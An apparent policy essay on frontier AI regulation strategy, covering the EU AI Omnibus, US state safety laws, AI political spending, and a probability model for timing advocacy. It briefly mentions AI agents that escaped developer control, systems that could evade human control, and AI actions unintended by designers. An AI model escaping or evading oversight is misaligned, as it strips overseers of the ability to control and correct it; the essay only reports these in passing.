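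The company promises had the weakest legal form of all, but legislators later built on them. In Europe, keeping such promises is now one way to comply with the AI Act. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed a code of practice that helps them do so, according to the European Commission (2026).

The EU has amended the AI Act to delay many of its duties for high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, in November 2025, and Parliament approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). They took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or policing, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU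 AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law firm notes that many of the technical standards companies need are still unfinished.

Opinions differ on how much this weakened the law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, sides with those who think the act demands too much and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. On that view, the EU only gained time. Legislators also tightened the act in places, banning AI tools that create child sexual abuse material or fake nude images of real people, and they widened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models.

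The rules for high-risk uses, the centrepiece of the 2021 proposal, were therefore late. The chapter on general-purpose models, which negotiators worked out after ChatGPT, stayed on schedule. This is probably because the high-risk rules affect many companies in dozens of industries, while the general-purpose chapter binds a small number of developers, and the AI Office had spent a year in talks with them before it could punish anyone.

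A statute can survive for years and achieve little if nobody enforces it. Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that there is now a whistleblower channel and a panel of 60 independent experts. But officials still prefer to try talks first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. Stanciuc reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about their escaped agents.

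The Omnibus is also evidence about whether legislators can amend an imperfect law. They took about eight months, much less than the original act had needed. But they were in a hurry because a deadline was approaching for thousands of companies, and most of their changes made the law less burdensome. The ban on fake nudes shows that they could also add rules quickly when the victims were visible, but frontier risks seldom have visible victims.

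### From SB 1047 to Illinois

California's SB 1047 is the usual example of an early push that went wrong. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 to regulate models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before the final votes, he dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Both chambers passed it by about three to one, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

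Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, and asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and outside assessment. Wiener adapted a new bill, SB 53, to the group's findings, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called it a positive step.

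New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, began as a tougher bill. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws, but only once the sponsors agreed to amendments that removed the ban, reduced the fines and brought the text close to California's law.

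Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two laws, and it adds independent audits. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed the Illinois bill.

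| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". The laws mostly require disclosure. California dropped the audit requirement, and Illinois restored it two years later than SB 1047 would have required audits. No state has restored SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases or its shutdown requirement.

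### Did the failed bill make enemies or prepare the ground?

People who favour holding back can read this history as a warning. Scattered critics learned to work together during the fight over SB 1047, and the industry then sought federal preemption in 2025. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz went on to fund a political network against state AI laws. Meanwhile, the safety side gave up the only provisions that could have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model.

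The other reading is that SB 1047 softened people up for a later law, which Kingdon says even a bill with no chance of becoming law can do. After a year of argument over shutdown switches, a duty to publish a safety plan looked moderate. The expert report that gave Newsom a reason to sign SB 53 existed only because he had vetoed SB 1047. Companies that had learned what a stricter law might contain also had more reason to accept a mild one.

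SB 1047's successors had an easier time than it did, though they also asked for less. Illinois is the best test of whether SB 1047 created lasting opposition, because legislators there restored a demanding provision. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that the Illinois bill passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0. Those margins make it unlikely that the fight over SB 1047 created strong and lasting opposition.

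But other things had changed by then. Those votes came in May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and OpenAI later attributed its support for some of the California bills to the jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI was also pursuing its plan to build a national standard out of similar state laws. SB 1047 probably helped make disclosure acceptable, but there is little sign that it did the same for limits on what companies may release.

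### Money for and against regulation

The clearest sign of organised opposition is Leading the Future, a political network that OpenAI's Greg Brockman helps fund. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. The network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has received $40 million from Anthropic. Both networks are made up of super PACs and related organisations. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

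Groups that want more AI regulation spent more on federal races than groups close to the industry. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that they had spent $44.4 million by 6 November and the industry groups $27.9 million, for a total of $72.3 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another count of $79 million across 68 seats. Neither total includes races for state office. In those races, AI money went mainly to eight states, including California, Texas and Illinois, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

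The most expensive contest was June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending helped defeat a sponsor of the RAISE Act, but the winner was not an opponent of it. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, said in Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure.

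In November Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two of its groups spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. The winning candidates it backed were mostly in safe seats, and such victories are weak evidence of influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with the cryptocurrency industry's largest group, Fairshake, which claimed to have won about 92 per cent of its races but won only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

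The safety side's results are no easier to interpret. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener in Pelosi's old San Francisco district, while most of its Republicans lost. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which also campaign against the industry, claim that all 11 of their targets lost, but they counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice. Nearly all the others were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the AI money did. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, accept that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, although they write for the Center for AI Safety and had an incentive to claim a victory.

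Political money can also work by frightening legislators it never targets. This effect is harder to measure, and Bores's defeat may have made some state politicians more cautious. But after Leading the Future claimed victories in Illinois's congressional primaries that spring, no member of the state's house voted against SB 315. By October the industry groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028, so the opposition may last even though its first campaign went badly.

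### Did working with Biden make AI safety partisan?

Some critics of the early push think it tied AI safety to one party. Safety advocates got their main American successes from a Democratic president, Joe Biden, whose executive order combined reporting rules for frontier models with measures on civil rights and workers' interests. The 2024 Republican platform attacked the whole order for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That attack would have been harder to make if the frontier rules had stood alone.

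Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order is weaker evidence of partisanship than it looks. He cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, on subjects from climate to immigration, so he might have revoked the AI order even if it had contained no civil-rights provisions. His administration then kept the AI Safety Institute and included tests for biological and cyber risks in its own AI action plan. It evidently objected more to regulation and to Biden's policies in general than to the study of frontier risks.

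Republican and Democratic voters had similar levels of concern about AI in 2025, when Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Legislators have also crossed party lines repeatedly. Nearly every senator voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, though partly for tactical reasons, and the kill-switch and agent-security bills of 2026 have sponsors from both parties.

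Party still matters when a bill comes up for signature. All three states with a frontier safety law have Democratic governors and legislatures, and the firmest opponent of binding federal rules is a Republican president. It is fairer to say that the two parties' leaders have split over regulation than that AI safety has become a Democratic cause.

That could change, and the 2026 elections may do more to change it than Biden's order did. Public First tried to build support in both parties and lost most of its Republicans. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry. If they succeed, Republicans will have a stronger reason to oppose the next safety bill than they had in 2023.

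### What would 2025 have looked like without the push of 2023?

Any claim about the harm done by the early push for binding rules depends on a guess about what would have happened in the United States if advocates had spent 2023 and 2024 quietly building institutions and had never asked for such rules.

Some of what would have happened without early action is easier to guess than the rest. AI played a small part in the 2024 presidential campaign, so Trump would very probably still have won and cancelled much of what Biden had done. State legislators would still have introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025, most of them about matters other than frontier safety, and companies would still have complained about a patchwork of state laws. Mythos might also have produced some demand for disclosure laws in 2026 even if California had never argued about SB 1047, but legislators would have had no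 tested text to copy.

In Britain, the early push for AI safety worked through a Conservative prime minister, and the Labour government that replaced him kept the AI Safety Institute. Early action therefore doesn't have to make AI safety a partisan cause. The comparison with the United States is only partial, though, because British parties were much less divided over technology than American ones, and the institute imposed no duties that anyone would have wanted to repeal.

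A network like Leading the Future would probably have existed by 2026 even without SB 1047, perhaps with less money or a later start. Leading the Future copied much of its method from Fairshake, which spent heavily in the 2024 elections to protect cryptocurrency companies. Andreessen Horowitz had already helped to fund Fairshake, so it did not need an AI safety bill to discover that approach. Leading the Future also appeared only in August 2025, eleven months after Newsom's veto but about eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, so the Senate vote may well have been the more immediate reason to start it.

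## Weighing the choice: a worked example

Nobody can test how 2023 would have gone without the early push, but advocates still have to decide what to do next. Much of their disagreement about timing comes from different estimates of a few probabilities, and a small model can show which of these matter most. The model and its numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured these probabilities.

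Suppose an organisation wants a particular law on frontier AI. It has to estimate:

- p, the chance that a push succeeds now;
- d, the chance that the resulting law lasts;
- w, the chance that another window opens while a law could still help;
- q, the chance of success in that later window;
- b, the amount that a failed push takes off q;
- a, the amount that preparation adds to q.

If the organisation pushes now, the law may pass and last, or the push may fail and the organisation may win in a later window, with its chances changed by the earlier failure. Its overall chance of getting a lasting law in time is roughly p·d + (1−p)·w·(q−b). That chance is roughly w·q if it holds back and w·(q+a) if it prepares.

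The starting numbers are p = 0.15, d = 0.5, w = 0.7, q = 0.4, b = 0.1 and a = 0.1.

| Assumptions | Push now | Hold back | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Later window unlikely (w = 0.3) | 0.152 | 0.12 | 0.150 |
| Failed push helps later ones (w = 0.7, b = −0.1) | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

With the starting numbers, preparing is clearly best. The immediate push contributes only 0.075, because the law probably won't pass and may not survive if it does. Most of the value of pushing still comes from the later window, and a failed first push cuts the chance of success there from 40 to 30 per cent.

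Preparing loses the most value when w falls to 0.3, because a draft is useless without a window. Pushing then leads by 0.002, which is far too small a difference to act on, but its lead grows as w falls further. An advocate might set w low because politicians may lose interest, or because AI may become dangerous before they regain it. Two people can agree completely about Congress and still disagree about timing if one expects dangerous AI in 2028 and the other in 2040.

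If w returns to 0.7 and a failed push helps later ones, as SB 1047 may have done, pushing now ranks first instead of last, because the organisation gets one attempt now and a better one later.

The chance of success now, p, matters less than one might expect. With the other starting numbers unchanged, it would have to rise to about 0.48 for pushing to beat preparing. In this model, holding back never beats preparing, but only because preparation is treated as free. Leicht's version of holding back also included building institutions, which is a form of preparation.

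### Does a failed bill hurt the next one?

The June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offers some evidence about b. After House Democrats rejected it, the two reworked it into the FRONTIER Act. In a statement from Representative Obernolte's office, the Democrat Scott Peters said he had supported the first draft so that members could develop a better bill, and that advice from researchers and advocates had improved it. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI developers, had criticised the first draft but praised the new bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions in a release carried by Capitol Releases. Both were endorsing the bill, but Purser's earlier criticism makes Purser's praise more credible.

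In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that the way the June draft failed did some harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan over preemption. Leicht thinks the draft would probably have failed anyway, but worries that other politicians will now expect an attack if they propose an unfamiliar compromise. Trahan kept going, and released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November. However, nobody knows how many other legislators saw the advertisements and decided to leave AI alone.

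Leicht describes the groups' rejection of the draft as a bet that they would gain by waiting. In the model's terms, they thought w and q were high. The November elections have since improved their position but have not yet led to a better law.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, every lasting law is a success, but some laws would do harm. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) describes proposals for federally licensed evaluators. People involved in writing the bills had mentioned possible conditions, such as requiring evaluators to be for-profit or barring them from taking money from funders linked to AI laboratories. Such conditions could exclude METR, a non-profit with long experience of testing frontier models, and let a laboratory choose a weaker evaluator that has official approval. This account is second-hand, and the meeting's confidentiality rules prevented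 the author from naming anyone. If it is right, a high chance of passing such a bill would be a reason to fix its text before pushing for it.

The formulas also discount early laws for the risk of repeal but not later ones, which favours waiting. If the same 50 per cent chance of survival applied to both, pushing would be worth 0.16, more than holding back (0.14) and nearly as much as preparing (0.175).

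The model also assigns the same value to a disclosure rule as to a power to stop a dangerous training run, and it leaves out the extra years of protection from an early law. An organisation should therefore make separate estimates for each proposal, and compare the proposals on how much good they would do as well as on their chance of passing.

Advocates can also combine the strategies by preparing a bill thoroughly and pushing it now. With the starting numbers, the benefit of preparation and the harm from failure cancel out, and the combination is worth 0.31, less than preparing alone. If a failed push does no harm, the combination is worth 0.37, more than preparing alone. Green-Lowe's group worked roughly this way.

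### What to do before the new Congress sits

For an American organisation deciding in December 2026, the most useful fact is that the next window opens in January, when the new Congress will certainly meet. The outgoing Congress has almost no time left, so p is close to zero for most safety bills. Even an organisation that expects dangerous AI soon can wait a few weeks. Chip export controls are an exception, since the year-end defence bill could still include them.

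The estimates change in January, when the new Congress becomes the present opportunity. The next opportunity may not come until a crisis or the 2028 elections. This raises p and lowers w, so the organisation should spend December preparing the proposals it intends to push early in 2027.

Independent evaluation of frontier models is the best candidate. In a letter released by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked for the next majority leader to have a "day-one plan" that includes support for outside evaluators. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen wanted mandatory evaluations. Van Hollen has since lost the leadership race, but Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January. Trahan said in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service that the full text of the updated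 FRONTIER Act would follow her summary, so advocates may still be able to influence the details.

This work doesn't require a large campaign. ethanelasky suggests sending a memo of no more than three pages to the congressional aide responsible for AI. A group could use the memo to ask for open hearings and for experienced non-profits to remain eligible as evaluators. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) consider Schumer's closed forums of 2023 a serious mistake.

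Leicht advises tying frontier safety to something voters already care about, because negotiators can easily drop a separate technical section. A child-safety bill, for example, could require tests for deception and excessive flattery instead of relying on age checks. The same tests would be useful for more dangerous models.

It is harder to decide how much to ask for. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) calls for decisive action from Congress rather than the states. The veto threat that Londono emphasises limits how much Congress can do. Trump might sign a bill that requires evaluations, especially if it includes some preemption of state laws, but probably not one that goes much further. Advocates should not concede preemption until the other side offers firm audit requirements.

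It is also worth waiting to ask for a vote on banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Hickenlooper wants the Senate to consider a ban, and Van Hollen's plan included one for systems that could evade human control. But Trump would almost certainly veto it, and the drafters would have to distinguish banned research from ordinary AI-assisted research. A lost vote would also put senators on record against the idea. Meanwhile, the organisation can publish a definition and invite criticism. Someone who thinks AI will automate its own development within a year or two would reasonably disagree, because for them w is too low to justify the delay.

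The organisation should draft, for later use, the measures that only a crisis is likely to make possible, such as a power to halt dangerous training. ethanelasky points out that several groups already have ambitious drafts, some aimed at pausing AI development and others at pacing it. Settling as many of the differences between these drafts as possible may be more useful than writing another.

### Measures that suit several futures

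Some choices depend much less on guessing w correctly. CFG's *AI Preparedness* looks for European policies that would work in five different futures:

- progress slows (Plateau);
- a few companies dominate (Big AI);
- the United States and China compete for military and economic advantage (Arms Race);
- an incident or strong evidence of danger leads to international cooperation (Diplomacy);
- AI automates its own development (Takeoff).

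CFG began with more than forty measures. Evaluators judged each one's urgency, political prospects and difficulty, and how well it would work across the futures. They also chose their own top ten. CFG kept twenty measures and rated six as very urgent. Three of the six would also make sense in the United States: hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure, and funding basic safety research.

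CFG says all of its recommendations need technical expertise inside government, so hiring is a good place for a small organisation to start. In Washington, the organisation could advocate more money for the government's testing center and for a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995. Van Hollen's plan included reviving the office. Congress could fund both through its annual spending bills, and their staff would be useful whether the next policy window opened in 2027 or 2030.

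This approach can rank a measure that is moderately useful in all five futures above one that is essential in the most dangerous future and unnecessary in the others. A power to halt training, for example, might matter enormously in Takeoff and hardly at all in Plateau. CFG's list is therefore a good guide to what to do first, but it doesn't justify giving up on drafting stronger measures. A policy that is useful in every future can also be hard to pass. CFG's own first recommendation, a unified European capital market, gets its lowest rating for political prospects.

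CFG warns governments against picking only a few items from its list, because the measures depend on one another. A government might be able to follow that advice, but a group with ten employees can't, so it has to know what other groups are doing.

### Dividing the work

Leicht argues in *The Flood* that no single organisation can cover every political bet. The groups that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws relied on a very broad alliance that included labour unions and child-safety campaigners. Most of those allies would refuse to accept preemption in exchange for frontier safety rules, so the groups can't easily pursue such a deal now. A separate organisation without those commitments could explore it. Other groups could present the same testing rule to Republicans as a security measure and to left-wing populists as a check on large companies.

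American charities also face legal limits on lobbying, so a research institute may need another group to campaign for its proposal.

The case for concentrating effort is that Democrats will lead on regulation and can't win without unions and child-safety groups, so safety advocates should put their money behind one strategy. Leicht takes this seriously but thinks extra spending soon achieves less and provokes opponents to spend too. He wants several "uncorrelated bets", so that one mistake doesn't damage all of them.

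That works only if the organisations are separate, with their own funders and staff. They should still tell one another what they are working on. Once ten capable groups are pressing for outside audits, an eleventh may add more by drafting emergency powers or helping the testing center recruit. Each organisation should estimate the difference its own work would make, which may be much smaller than the movement's overall chance of success.

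### When to change course

It is best to decide in advance what would justify a change of plan, because people who have spent a year on a bill will usually find reasons to continue. For the organisation in this example, these might be:

- A committee chair adopts its text and the White House indicates that Trump might sign it. The organisation should then move staff from drafting to lobbying.
- The bill has had no committee vote by early autumn 2027. Since Leicht expects the window to close late that year, the organisation should return to preparation.
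- AI starts to speed up its own development much faster than expected. The organisation should lower w and push for stronger measures, even at poor odds.
- A serious incident occurs. The organisation should release whichever part of its crisis draft fits.
- Negotiators keep preemption but remove the audits, or exclude the best evaluators. The organisation should oppose the bill, even if it helped to write it.

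Some of the evidence may arrive early. Claims Journal reports that in October House Democrats asked five leading AI companies to describe their security practices and any actions their systems took that the designers did not intend. Detailed answers could change estimates of the danger and the chance of passing a law.

The organisation should base changes to its plan more on what happens after a lost vote than on the loss itself. If the sponsors reintroduce the bill with more support, the failure probably did little harm and may have helped, so another push makes sense. If former supporters stop taking meetings, b was larger than the organisation thought, and it should let another group lead the next attempt.
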